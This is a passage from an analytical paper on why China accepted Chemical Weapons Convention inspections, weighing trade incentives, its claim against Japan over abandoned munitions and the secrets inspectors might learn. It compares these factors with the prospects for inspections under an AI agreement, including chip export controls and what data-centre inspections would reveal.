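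The treaty also contains broader promises about trade. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VI*, each member has the right to make, acquire, use and transfer toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, and members must apply the inspection rules in a way that avoids hampering economic or technological development. Article XI forbids members to maintain restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the treaty and would impede peaceful trade in chemicals, and requires them to review their national trade rules.

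The value of Article XI depends on which restrictions count as incompatible with the treaty. Article I forbids members to help anyone make chemical weapons, and many industrialised countries take this as grounds for continuing to require export licences, even for sales to other members. They coordinate their licensing through the Australia Group, an informal body they formed in 1985 after Iraq built a chemical arsenal largely with supplies from Western companies. The group's control list includes chemicals that are not on the treaty's schedules. According to a document published by the Acronym Institute, the United States certified when it joined the treaty that nothing in the text obliged it to weaken its national export controls.

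China has long objected to export controls on chemicals, and it kept pressing for freer trade. According to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China helped to promote four decisions at the OPCW's annual conference between 2005 and 2011 on carrying out Article XI, the treaty's promise of freer trade in chemicals. This suggests that China did not think the promise had been kept. Membership reliably spared China the treaty's own embargo on non-members, but it did not guarantee free trade in chemicals.

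### What China stood to lose

Chinese customs statistics put the country's chemical exports at about $10 billion in 1997, out of total exports of roughly $183 billion. Schedule 2 chemicals can have been only a small part of that $10 billion. American figures give a sense of the proportion. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro (1997) told its clients that about 100 US facilities handled reportable amounts of Schedule 2 chemicals, about 1,000 firms handled Schedule 3 chemicals, and about 3,000 manufacturers made other organic chemicals that the treaty covers. Schedule 2 therefore accounted for roughly one in forty of the American businesses affected.

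The American chemical manufacturers' association, which wanted the Senate to approve the treaty, warned in 1997 that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports. That was about 1% of the industry's exports of some $60 billion. If the same share had applied to China, the loss would have been

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million a year,

or about one-twentieth of 1% of all Chinese exports. This is only a rough guide, because the two countries sold different mixes of chemicals and a lobby had reason to choose a high figure. Still, the true amount would have to be many times larger before the lost exports alone could explain why China joined.

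Imports may have mattered more than exports. In 1997, China imported nearly twice as many chemicals as it exported, and the ban on Schedule 2 trade with countries outside the treaty covers both. These chemicals go into pesticides, medicines, plastics, inks and paints. Thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor, is also a solvent in ballpoint pen ink. Outside the treaty, China would have had to make all its Schedule 2 chemicals itself or buy them from the few other countries that had not joined.

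China's stake in export markets was also certain to grow with its chemical industry. By 2008 the country had about a third of the world's inspectable chemical sites, and NTI describes the sector as core to its economic development. The burden of inspection grew more slowly because of the annual ceiling on visits to most types of plant. The bargain therefore improved for China as its industry expanded, and officials who expected rapid growth could have foreseen this in the 1990s.

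Membership also gave China a way to answer suspicion, though this benefit is harder to measure. In 1993 the US government suspected that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying weapons precursors to Iran. It kept the ship out of the Persian Gulf until a joint Chinese and Saudi team had searched the cargo, according to a chronology by NTI (2011). The team found no precursors. The ship's owner demanded $12.93 million for lost revenue and damage to its reputation, and Washington refused to pay. In its protest, the Chinese foreign ministry cited as evidence of good faith that China had signed the chemical treaty eight months earlier. Beijing had also agreed to the search, so it was willing to accept an inspection it resented when a specific shipment depended on it.

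But joining the treaty did not protect Chinese exporters from American sanctions. On 22 May 1997, less than four weeks after the treaty took effect, the United States announced penalties under a 1991 US law against eight Chinese companies and individuals for selling precursors and production equipment to Iran. The Arms Control Association (1997) put the trade affected at only about $2 million a year. More sanctions followed between 2001 and 2005. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from this record that the treaty had removed one barrier to trade but left the United States free to impose others.

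### How much trade weighed with Beijing

In public, Chinese negotiators described the treaty mainly as a burden on industry. In August 1992 Hou Zhitong, who led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, complained that the draft would require declaration and verification of an extremely large number of irrelevant chemical plants. He predicted "grave difficulties" for the chemical industries of developing countries. At the signing ceremony the following January, Foreign Minister Qian Qichen said the treaty had drawbacks, especially in its verification rules, and hoped that practice would remedy them. These remarks suggest that China's chemical industry gave it reasons to hesitate as well as reasons to join. They don't show that China was indifferent to trade, because negotiators often complain to win concessions.

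Zanders and French, who worked at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argue that how much trade influences a state's decision to join the chemical weapons ban depends on how close the state is to a conflict in which chemical weapons matter. Several Central African states faced no chemical threat, so a ban added nothing to their security, and their main reason to join was the prospect of trade and technology. Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia belonged to a region with a chemical threat but were far from its centre. They traded in listed chemicals, and membership protected them from the coming embargo on non-members. Egypt and Syria linked chemical disarmament to Israel's nuclear weapons, and no trade benefit could outweigh that security concern.

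Zanders and French mention China only in passing, chiefly as a rival of India and Pakistan, and don't discuss why it joined, but their reasoning can be extended to it. By the mid-1990s China had lost its main reason to keep chemical weapons, and India and Pakistan had promised each other in August 1992 not to have them. China's position was therefore closer to Morocco's than to Egypt's. It had some security interest in the ban and no pressing need for the weapons, so trade could have influenced its decision. This reasoning implies that trade would have helped persuade China to join, but not that it was decisive.

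The timing of ratification suggests that something other than export access determined when China acted. China's foreign ministry says the legislature approved ratification in 1996, while NTI dates the approval to 25 April 1997. Most likely, the legislature voted in 1996 and the government completed the formalities on the later date. If so, China held back an approved ratification for months. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Senate consented by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, the day before China ratified. Beijing may have been waiting to see whether its strongest potential opponent would be bound too. But both governments were also working to the same deadline, so the sequence is weak evidence at most.

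Trade can't explain why China hurried to meet that deadline. The ban on Schedule 2 trade was still three years away, so China could have joined in 1999 and lost almost no trade. But it would have missed the founding of the OPCW. The first conference of members was due within 30 days of the treaty taking effect, and it had to approve the rules and guidelines that negotiators had drafted. Only citizens of member states could become inspectors or other staff. The conference also elected the Executive Council, in which Asia has nine of the 41 seats. As a rule, four of the nine go to the Asian members with the most significant chemical industries, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VIII*. China's industry therefore gave it a strong claim to a seat on the council, which oversees inspections, once it joined.

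Other accounts of Chinese policy in this period put less weight on trade in chemicals. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000), link China's more cooperative approach to its effort to repair its international image after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. Medeiros, in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002), stresses American incentives and pressure. China's leaders saw stable relations with the United States as crucial to their economic goals because it supplied advanced technology and bought Chinese exports. His detailed cases concern nuclear and missile exports, so they are indirect evidence about the chemical treaty. If he is right, access to the American economy as a whole mattered far more to Beijing than the right to sell chemicals such as thiodiglycol.

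Trade was probably a supporting reason for China to accept chemical inspections. The treaty's embargo threatened a small but growing part of China's commerce, and staying out would have damaged its reputation as a supplier. Avoiding these harms helped justify a small inspection burden, but would not have justified a large one.

### AI in Chinese economic strategy

AI has a larger place in China's economic plans than scheduled chemicals ever had. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for an "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through research, manufacturing, consumer goods, public services and government. It wants AI-equipped devices and software agents to reach a usage rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It is unclear how officials will measure usage, but the targets give ministries and local governments a reason to promote AI almost everywhere. The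 Communist Party endorsed the initiative in its proposals for the five-year plan covering 2026 to 2030. It also called for "extraordinary measures" to master core technologies, and listed integrated circuits first among them.

China's AI industry is still fairly small. The industry ministry estimated its core output in 2025 at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $170 billion), less than 1% of gross domestic product. The government mainly hopes that AI will benefit the rest of the economy. An inspection agreement that slowed AI development could therefore hold back factories, hospitals and banks that never train a model. The chemical treaty affected much less of the economy because it left companies free to make and use nearly every chemical they already sold.

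Private companies do much of China's AI development. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model that came close to the best American systems of the time in mathematics and programming. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi family of models. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the files of their main models, known as weights, and Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its models, so outsiders can download and run them.

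### Why refusing AI inspections closes no market

No Chinese AI company currently loses customers because its government refuses AI inspections. No AI treaty requires members to admit inspectors and bans trade with non-members, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for Schedule 2 chemicals. Some governments have restricted Chinese AI products for other reasons. In early 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app over its handling of personal data, and Australia banned the company's products from government devices on security grounds. Letting inspectors count chips in Chinese data centres would not resolve either concern.

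Governments could create such a ban by agreeing to buy AI services only from countries that accept inspection. It would be harder to enforce than the chemical ban. Customs officers can check the papers for a shipment of thiodiglycol when it passes through a port, but a company in a member state could download a published Chinese model and run it on its own computers without paying or contacting the developer. The ban would work better against cloud services, which have contracts and invoices. But Alibaba earns most of its revenue in China, and the Chinese government could respond by steering more domestic business to its own companies.

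This kind of trade pressure also requires many countries to take part. By the time the Schedule 2 ban took effect, most of the world's chemical producers and customers were in countries that had joined the treaty, so a country outside it had few places left to trade. An AI agreement would start with a handful of countries, perhaps only two. If the United States and its allies closed their markets to Chinese AI, Chinese companies could still sell in Southeast Asia, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America, where many customers care more about price than about who inspects the supplier.

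### Chip controls and the drive for self-sufficiency

The AI trade barrier that affects China most is on imports, and it applies whatever China does about verification. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The stated purpose was to keep the technology from strengthening China's armed forces, and the rules offered no relief in exchange for inspections.

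Washington has since loosened and tightened these controls several times, for reasons unrelated to China's conduct on inspections. In April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia had designed for China to fit within the earlier limits. It reversed this decision in July, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue from H20 sales in China. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%, while Nvidia's newest generation of chips remained off limits.

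The chemical treaty's trade rule applied to every country outside the treaty, its terms were public years in advance, and a government could escape it by joining. Chip controls, by contrast, are the policy of the United States and some of its allies, and the American president can change them at any time. They give Chinese planners reason to see foreign supply as unreliable, and the obvious response is to build a domestic supply. In May 2024 the Chinese government set up its third national chip investment fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

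China has made progress in producing its own AI chips, but slowly. Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, published plans in September 2025 for new models of its Ascend series up to 2028, but it has difficulty making enough of them. The leading Chinese chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, because the Dutch government bars their only manufacturer from selling them to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. This may be an underestimate, because American officials have an incentive to say that their controls are working.

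Smugglers supply part of the rest. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as the central figure. The wide range shows how little outsiders know about the number of advanced chips in China. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a single network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

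Both developments make inspection harder as well as less attractive. Even a simple count of chips would rely partly on the manufacturers' sales records. For chips made in China, Chinese companies hold those records. For smuggled chips, the records name a buyer in another country, and declaring the chips would amount to admitting that someone had broken American law. The owners of smuggled chips would want to keep inspectors away even if they were complying with an AI agreement. Chemical companies had no comparable reason to hide their purchases, because the treaty confirmed their right to buy chemicals.

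### The value of access to foreign chips

But the smuggling also implies that legal access to the best foreign chips is still worth a lot to Chinese companies, which would not pay middlemen and risk losing their shipments if domestic chips were good enough. If the United States offered that access in return for inspections, China would have a trade incentive to accept them after all, possibly a larger one than the chemical treaty provided.

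The value of access to foreign chips falls as domestic chips improve. Suppose a foreign chip does twice the work of a Chinese one. A company that wants the computing power of 100,000 foreign chips then needs 200,000 Chinese ones, plus the electricity and buildings to run them. If the Chinese chip reaches 80% of the foreign one's speed, the company needs only 125,000, which is 25,000 extra chips instead of 100,000. Foreign designers keep improving their chips too, so the gap may not close this much, or at all. But Chinese policy aims to close it, and a government that expects to succeed will not accept permanent inspections for a temporary benefit. In the chemical case, by contrast, the trade at stake grew each year.

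The Chinese government, which would have to agree to any inspections, also appears to want foreign chips less than Chinese companies do. In July 2025, just after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia product made for the Chinese market. Officials may have been bargaining for better chips or trying to secure customers for Huawei. Either way, they were willing to let companies go without hardware that was legally available.

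China would also have to believe that the chips would keep coming. The United States sanctioned Chinese chemical sellers within a month of China's entry into the chemical weapons treaty, and it had reserved the right to keep its export controls even on fellow members. Some researchers have proposed offering China chips in exchange for verification. That offer would need to be harder to withdraw than access to the chemical trade was, because an American president could stop further shipments with a new rule after inspectors had already learned about China's data centres.

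Even a dependable supply might not persuade Beijing to accept inspections if it sees AI as central to its security. In Zanders and French's comparison, trade benefits influenced states for which chemical weapons were a distant concern, but had no effect on states such as Egypt and Syria that saw them as a counterweight to a stronger enemy. China was near the first group on chemical weapons, but its military plans for AI put it much closer to the second on that technology.

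## The claim the treaty gave China against Japan

Joining the Chemical Weapons Convention also gave China a legal claim on Japan, which must destroy the chemical weapons that its army had left in China by 1945. Beijing talks about this benefit more than any other. China (2026) made it the first point of its statement to the OPCW's Executive Council in March, as it had at the annual conference the previous November. There is no obvious equivalent for AI, because no country has used AI to do China comparable harm that it could now repair.

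### What the Japanese army left behind

Japan began using chemical weapons in China in 1937. Evans (1997), in *Destruction of Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China*, gives an estimate of 80,000 Chinese casualties and 10,000 deaths, while a position paper by China (2023) puts casualties above 200,000. As defeat approached, the Japanese army hid its unused chemical weapons. Deng and Evans (1997), in *Social and Environmental Aspects of Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China*, describe one unit that dropped drums of chemical agent from a railway bridge into a river and another that buried more than 200 drums in two pits.

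Builders, farmers and dredging crews have been finding these weapons by accident ever since. In 1987, workers in the north-eastern town of Fulaerji set fire to a barrel to find out what was in it, and the mustard agent inside injured over 200 people. China counts about 2,000 casualties since the war.

For decades China had few ways to make Japan act. The two governments rarely discussed the weapons, and Japan held that their joint communiqué of 1972 had settled all claims for war reparations. Under the treaty, Japan could agree to destroy the weapons without reopening the question of what it owed for the whole war, in which China lost $500 billion or more by some estimates. According to Deng and Evans, bilateral talks began in 1991, when both governments realised that the treaty would make the state that abandoned weapons responsible for them.

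### What China asked for in 1992

On 27 February 1992 the Chinese delegate Hu Xiaodi put China's case to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where governments were negotiating the treaty. The *Final Record of the 614th Plenary Meeting* (1992) records him as saying that China had found about 2.3 million abandoned chemical munitions and had destroyed or partly treated some 300,000, leaving about 2 million. Hu did not name Japan, referring only to "a foreign State". He also denied that the abandoned munitions were a mere "historical problem" for a few victims, and asked for a principle that would bind every member.

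China's *Proposals on the Issue of Abandoned Chemical Weapons* (1992) put this principle into draft treaty language. The table compares that draft with the final treaty text, most of which Japan's Cabinet Office reproduces in *Abandoned Chemical Weapons (ACW) projects in China*.

| Point | China's draft | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Where the weapons lie | On the territory of "another State" | On the territory of "another State Party", meaning another member |
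| Weapons covered | Those abandoned at any time, past or future | Those abandoned after 1 January 1925 |
| Deadline | Five years after the treaty takes effect, or two years after a later discovery | Ten years after the treaty takes effect, with extensions to 15 years at most |
| Resources | The abandoning state bears "the responsibility" | The abandoning state provides all necessary money, technology, experts and facilities |
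| If the abandoning state is not a member | The OPCW must help if asked | The host destroys the weapons and may ask for help |

China got the principle it wanted, and clearer language on money than it had proposed. The cut-off date did not weaken its claim, since Japan's chemical attacks began in 1937. China lost on the deadline, which doubled. The Chinese paper also said the abandoning state should be responsible for "undoing the consequences" of using such weapons, but the treaty requires it only to destroy them. China still presses Japan to deal with contaminated soil and water.

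The change from "another State" to "another State Party" matters most for explaining why China joined. Under China's wording, Japan would have had to do the clean-up once it joined, even if China stayed out. The final wording required this of Japan only if China joined too.

The claim would also have been worthless unless Japan joined the treaty. If Japan had not, China would have been responsible for destroying the weapons Japan had left on Chinese soil. But Japan ratified in September 1995, 19 months before China did, so China knew when it ratified that Japan would be obliged to destroy them.

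### How the claim works in practice

Both countries have duties under the treaty. Japan must declare what it abandoned, provide all the resources and meet the deadlines. China must declare what it finds and provide "appropriate cooperation", which the treaty does not define. The two governments agreed on the details themselves. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says they signed memoranda in 1999 and 2012, and that China agreed to let Japan destroy the weapons on Chinese territory.

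The work starts when China reports a find. Japanese officials visit to confirm that the weapons are Japanese, and then a team digs them up, stores them and takes them to a destruction plant. OPCW inspectors check the stores and plants. When the pandemic stopped these inspections, the OPCW and the two governments arranged a virtual inspection of the largest site in 2022. China has accepted a form of remote inspection, though at a Japanese-funded plant that destroys Japanese weapons.

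The treaty also gives China a regular audience for its complaints. Japan has to brief the Executive Council, which reviews progress during the year, and all members meet at an annual conference. In November 2026 China held a side event there that drew more than 100 representatives from over 40 countries, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). A few months earlier, China had invited the OPCW's Director-General, the Council's chair and diplomats from 12 countries to tour the sites, as People's Daily Online (2026) reported in Japanese.

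China asked the OPCW to "reinforce its monitoring and verification efforts" at the Japanese sites in *Statement By the Head of the Chinese Delegation During the General Debate* (2025), published by its foreign ministry. But it opposes any added burden on companies from inspections of its own chemical industry. Its objections to foreign inspectors therefore seem to depend on whose conduct they are checking.

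### What Japan has destroyed

Japan was slow to start. It first excavated weapons in 2000 and began destroying them at Nanjing in October 2010, three years after the original deadline for destroying them all. The main site is Haerbaling, in Jilin province near the North Korean border, where excavation began in 2012 and destruction in 2014.

By the end of March 2026, Japan had recovered 183,241 munitions and similar items across China and destroyed 149,378 of them, about 82%, according to *Progress of the Abandoned Chemical Weapons Disposal Project* (2026), a Japanese-language report by Japan's Cabinet Office. Japan destroyed more than half of those 149,378 items in the last three fiscal years, after installing larger blast chambers at Haerbaling.

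By then the project had cost Japan about 586.6 billion yen, or about 3.9 million yen for each item destroyed. Spread over the 27 fiscal years since 1999, that is about 22 billion yen a year, or a little under $200 million at the exchange rates of the time. This is nearly twice the roughly $100 million in yearly exports that China might have lost to the treaty's trade embargo, and the lost profit on those exports would have been much smaller. The claim on Japan was therefore probably worth more money to China than protection from the embargo. Chinese officials could not have known the final cost, but they believed there were 2 million munitions to clear, so they must have expected it to be large.

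China says Japan has missed four deadlines, in 2007, 2012, 2016 and 2022. The 2012 deadline was the treaty's outer limit, which members may "in no case" exceed. The Council nevertheless approved a plan for continuing the work after 2012, and has approved two more plans since. It had some room to do this because, as Evans explains, it can relax the timetable for old weapons that are too decayed to use. Japan's main penalty for lateness has been criticism.

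Under the current plan, Japan must finish destroying the weapons at Haerbaling by the end of 2027. It intends to stop digging there in September of that year and destroy the last weapons in November, which leaves little room for delay. Other parts of the plan are already behind schedule. Japan was supposed to try to finish excavating at three other sites by the end of 2025, but work continues at all of them. At Liaoyuan, where two tanks hold a large quantity of agent, destruction was due to start in early 2026, but Japan now expects to begin full-scale recovery in 2027 or later.

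### Why the estimates fell

The 183,241 items recovered are less than a tenth of the 2 million that Hu said remained. Japan could not have missed most of a stockpile that size at sites it has dug up, so most of the difference must come from early estimates that were too high.

China attributed 1.8 million of the munitions to Jilin province, mostly the area around Haerbaling. Hu acknowledged that most were still underground and that nobody could verify the number before excavation. In 1996 a Japanese survey team estimated 700,000 for the same province. According to Evans, the team had counted 450 munitions in one cubic metre of a burial pit and 465 in a cubic metre of another, and extrapolated from those counts. At that density, 700,000 munitions would fill about 1,530 cubic metres. If the pits were on average a quarter as densely packed as the two samples, the same volume would hold 175,000.

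Later work suggests an error of about this size. In their declarations to the OPCW, the two governments estimated that there were 300,000 to 400,000 at Haerbaling. Japan has since excavated much of the site and now estimates 100,000 to 200,000, according to *The Haerbaling Project* (2026), another Japanese-language report by the Cabinet Office. Japan had recovered 100,163 by March 2026. If it keeps up the past year's record pace until September 2027, it will have recovered roughly 140,000.

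Each government had an interest in its own figure, since China was the claimant and Japan was paying. But the excavation supports the lower numbers, at least for Haerbaling. It is weaker evidence about the rest of China, where Japan has recovered another 83,078 items and new finds continue.

### Two accounts of the delay

China blames the delay on Japan's lack of effort. In its 2023 position paper, China says that Japan put in too little money and attention, failed to solve technical problems such as recovering weapons from riverbeds, and never supplied full information on where its army buried them. At the 2026 conference, the Chinese delegation added that Japan had cut the project's budget by 22% that year while increasing its own defence budget.

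Japan (2023) answers that it has paid for everything and that the work is inherently slow. The shells are corroded, winters in northern China are too harsh for the work, and the pandemic stopped operations for long periods. A leak at Haerbaling injured workers as recently as May 2026. Japan also says it gave China all the information it had, including wartime production and deployment records in 1993 and interviews with former soldiers in 2006 and 2007. There may be little left to give, since the Japanese army burned documents before it surrendered.

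Some Japanese officials think China is the one holding back information. A former head of the Japanese office in charge told the Cabinet Office's expert panel on the project (2026) that he had asked China for its data on burial sites and got little. He assumed China had such data because the land is Chinese. This is plausible for Haerbaling, since a Chinese county committee oversaw two burial pits in the area in the 1950s and early 1960s and brought in weapons from elsewhere. Some delays also have causes on the Chinese side. One destruction plant is two years late because Japan could not obtain land at the agreed location.

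Both accounts are partly right. Corrosion and winter can't explain why Japan destroyed nothing until 2010. Its yearly output rose roughly fivefold between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2025, which suggests that more equipment could have sped up the work earlier. But the work takes place on Chinese soil, so Chinese permits and cooperation also limit its pace.

The work has continued even though relations between the two countries deteriorated sharply in late 2025. One member of the Japanese panel cynically explained that the project now benefits only China. Japan also pays the Chinese government for labour, equipment and administration under contracts the two sides negotiate directly. His remark reflects Japanese frustration, but it fits China's wider conduct at the OPCW, where China cooperates readily when the work serves its interests.

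### How much the claim explains

The best direct evidence that the claim decided China's membership is a recollection by the panel's chair, who said in June 2026 that when the project began, China would not join the treaty unless someone dealt with Haerbaling. But the chair cited no document, was speaking about events some three decades earlier, and may have been repeating what Japanese officials believed at the time.

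The public record from 1992 is weaker. Hu called the abandoned weapons one of the most urgent tasks in the negotiations, but he listed them alongside other unresolved issues, such as challenge inspections and the verification of civilian industry. He did not say that China would stay out if its demands were not met, but negotiators often keep such threats private, so his silence proves little either way.

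China could also have pursued Japan through bilateral talks, and Japan might have cleaned up some of the weapons anyway for the sake of good relations. However, the history before 1991 suggests that Japan would have done much less without the treaty. Deng and Evans report that Japan at first denied responsibility, citing a lack of evidence, and said it had sent only incapacitating agents such as tear gas to China. It accepted that most of the weapons were its own, and that some were lethal, only after joint surveys that began while governments were negotiating the treaty.

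The claim helps explain why China accepted inspections of its own factories. The treaty allows no reservations to its articles, so China could not accept the clause on abandoned weapons and refuse the rest. It also could not easily leave later, because Japan owes the duty to destroy those weapons only to a fellow member. The claim therefore gave China a continuing reason to tolerate routine inspections, unlike the one-off advantages of joining. This incentive should weaken as Japan finishes the work, although new finds and the dispute over contaminated soil could sustain it for decades.

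The claim was probably a major reason for China to join, and a stronger one than trade in scheduled chemicals. China might have joined without it, since China already had little use left for chemical weapons and also cared about its reputation. Even so, the claim made the inspections easier to defend at home, because officials could present the treaty as a way to get justice from Japan.

### What China could claim under an AI agreement

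An AI agreement could contain a general rule on harm, for example that a state must repair damage its AI systems cause abroad. The wording would resemble the rule China proposed in 1992. But when China proposed that rule, it knew it would be a claimant, and it had no known chemical weapons on foreign soil for which another state could pursue it. With AI, China could not be sure whether it would be making claims or facing them. Chinese companies publish models that people run worldwide, and the United States already accuses China of cyberattacks, so Beijing might see a general duty of repair as a risk.

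China would therefore have to look for claims on the United States that don't depend on a past injury, such as the right to inspect American AI laboratories. China might value this right highly, since it would otherwise have to trust its main rival's word. But Washington would be very unlikely to grant it without inspecting Chinese laboratories in return. The clause on abandoned weapons gave Japan no comparable right, and inspections under that clause pose little risk to Chinese secrets because they examine what the Japanese army left behind. Mutual laboratory inspections couldn't benefit China without adding to the risk to its secrets, which the benefit was supposed to offset.

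China could also claim advance notice of large American training runs. This is easier to imagine because it would burden the United States less and reveal less. The chemical treaty's 30-day notice for transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals is a modest precedent. But China would surely have to give notice as well, and American notices would be useful to China only if it could check that no runs were left out. Late compliance would also do more harm than it does under the chemical treaty. If Japan destroys a shell in 2027 instead of 2007, China loses 20 years of safety around the site, but the shell is still gone. If Washington announces a training run after it has finished, the model already exists and the notice has lost most of its purpose.

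Relief from American chip controls comes closest to a one-sided duty like Japan's, because the United States would have to act and China would benefit. But Japan came to accept that the weapons were its own, and few governments would defend leaving them in the ground. The United States regards its chip controls as legitimate self-defence and would treat lifting them as a concession, expecting something in return. It could also reimpose the controls later, whereas the destruction of Japan's shells is permanent.

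Chip relief would also be hard to reconcile with the aim of an AI agreement. Destroying Japan's weapons was part of the chemical treaty's purpose, so China could present a national grievance as a rule for everyone. An agreement to limit AI would be meant to restrain the growth of computing power or the largest training runs. If it rewarded China with advanced chips, it would increase the Chinese computing capacity that inspectors had to monitor, and American opponents would quickly point this out.

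## What inspectors would learn in a chemical plant and in a data centre

The fifth condition concerns what a government gives up by allowing inspections, whatever a treaty offers in return. Inspectors always learn some things that have nothing to do with compliance, and a government tolerates this more easily when those things matter little. Chinese chemical plants had trade secrets but few military ones, and the treaty gave their owners ways to protect both. A data centre that trains large AI models holds more valuable secrets, and inspectors would be much more likely to see them while checking compliance.

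### Why reassurance and exposure go together

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments rarely agree to limit weapons partly because a state that lets its rival look wherever it likes also reveals where it is weak. They consider the usual explanation, that each government fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could always prove its compliance by allowing that access.

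Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. If one leaves out the discounting of future gains, this requires

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus the agreement creates, which a cheater stands to lose. G is the cheater's gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. If λ is 0.10, τ must be at least about 44% to deter cheating. If arming becomes quicker and λ rises to 0.15, τ must be at least about 76%.

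There is also a ceiling on how much monitoring can reveal. Above it, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it learns, through an attack or an arms build-up, than by keeping to the agreement. If the ceiling in this example were 60%, an agreement would be possible in the slower case but not in the quicker one. Without a ceiling, the two states could always find an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. Nobody can measure these quantities for AI, but the model shows why faster progress and more sensitive sites both make agreement harder.

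Coe and Vaynman expect the most trouble when the forbidden activity is small, quick or similar to permitted activity, and when the inspected state keeps other secrets in the same places. They also expect more trouble in closed states, whose governments hide much that a free press would publish elsewhere. Iraq, an extreme case, by their account kept obstructing inspectors after suspending its weapons programmes, because it feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

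China is a closed state in this sense, so any inspection should be more damaging to it than to, say, Germany. It accepted chemical inspections anyway, which suggests that something about chemical plants limited the damage.

### Where chemicals and AI fall

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains such differences with two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and what they see does more damage to the inspected state when integration is high.

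They applied this scheme to 24 military technologies. Five spent at least part of their history in what they call the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and integration is high: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. The only arms control agreement to emerge there, the treaty against biological weapons, has no inspection system.

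Chemicals partly escaped the dead zone. In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate chemicals low on distinguishability. The nerve agent sarin and ethylene glycol, an ordinary industrial compound, are both clear, odourless liquids, and much of the equipment in a chemical plant can serve military or civilian purposes. Civilian integration is high because nearly every industry uses chemicals, but military integration is low because armies left chemical weapons to small specialist units. An inspector in a pesticide factory therefore learns almost nothing about the host country's aircraft or missiles.

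This matters because Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments protect military secrets first and economic ones second. The treaty's negotiators still worried about economic secrets, and they addressed this through managed access and with help from chemical companies, whose plants domestic inspectors already visited in many countries.

For AI, Vaynman and Volpe predict "insurmountable challenges". They expect military and civilian systems to look alike, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, and they expect both the economy and the armed forces to use AI almost everywhere. They are extrapolating, since their data set covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. In the appendix, they give quick ratings to some technologies outside the data set, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, and put both in the dead zone. But they caution that states have had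 little reason to limit such technologies, so the lack of agreements on them proves little.

Their prediction also concerns limits on military AI. An agreement on the size of training runs would apply to both civilian and military runs, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. This would remove part of the detection problem but would not address integration, because the chips performing a permitted civilian run may be in the same building as chips the army uses.

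### Inside a chemical plant

When a plant uses thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor, to make ink, inspectors want to know whether any of the chemical has gone missing. Suppose the records show that 100 tonnes arrived during the year. If 88 tonnes went into the ink, 2 went into the waste and 10 remain in the tank, the inspectors have accounted for all of it. They need these totals and some evidence that the totals are true, but not the reaction temperature, the catalyst or the customers' names. They can work out from the totals how efficiently the plant uses its raw material, but not how the company achieves this.

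Sampling is more intrusive, because a full analysis of the ink could reveal its recipe. Where managed access applies, the host can limit the test to chemicals on the treaty's lists. The inspectors then learn whether a listed chemical is present, which is what matters for the treaty, but they learn nothing about the rest of the mixture, so the company's recipe stays secret.

Even a careless inspection of a chemical plant would do limited harm. A spy who memorised the pipe layout would still have to build a factory, and a competitor could already buy the plant's ink and analyse it.

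### Inside a data centre

Inspectors at a data centre would start with a fairly similar task, counting chips, but they would have to go further to establish how large a training run was. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists the information a monitor might seek: chip inventories, how the chips connect, how heavily the operator uses them, network traffic and the training workload itself. The table shows what each check might expose.

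| What inspectors check | What it tells them about compliance | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | The most computing the site can do | Smuggled chips, and how far China depends on foreign or domestic ones |
| Network layout | How many chips can work together on one run | Technical bottlenecks, and how fast the state could mobilise computing power |
| Utilisation | How much computing took place | Breakdowns of domestic chips, and the timing of experiments |
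| Logs | Which jobs ran, when and for whom | Military and intelligence customers |
| Code, data and model | Whether the job was the declared one | Training methods and the model's weights |

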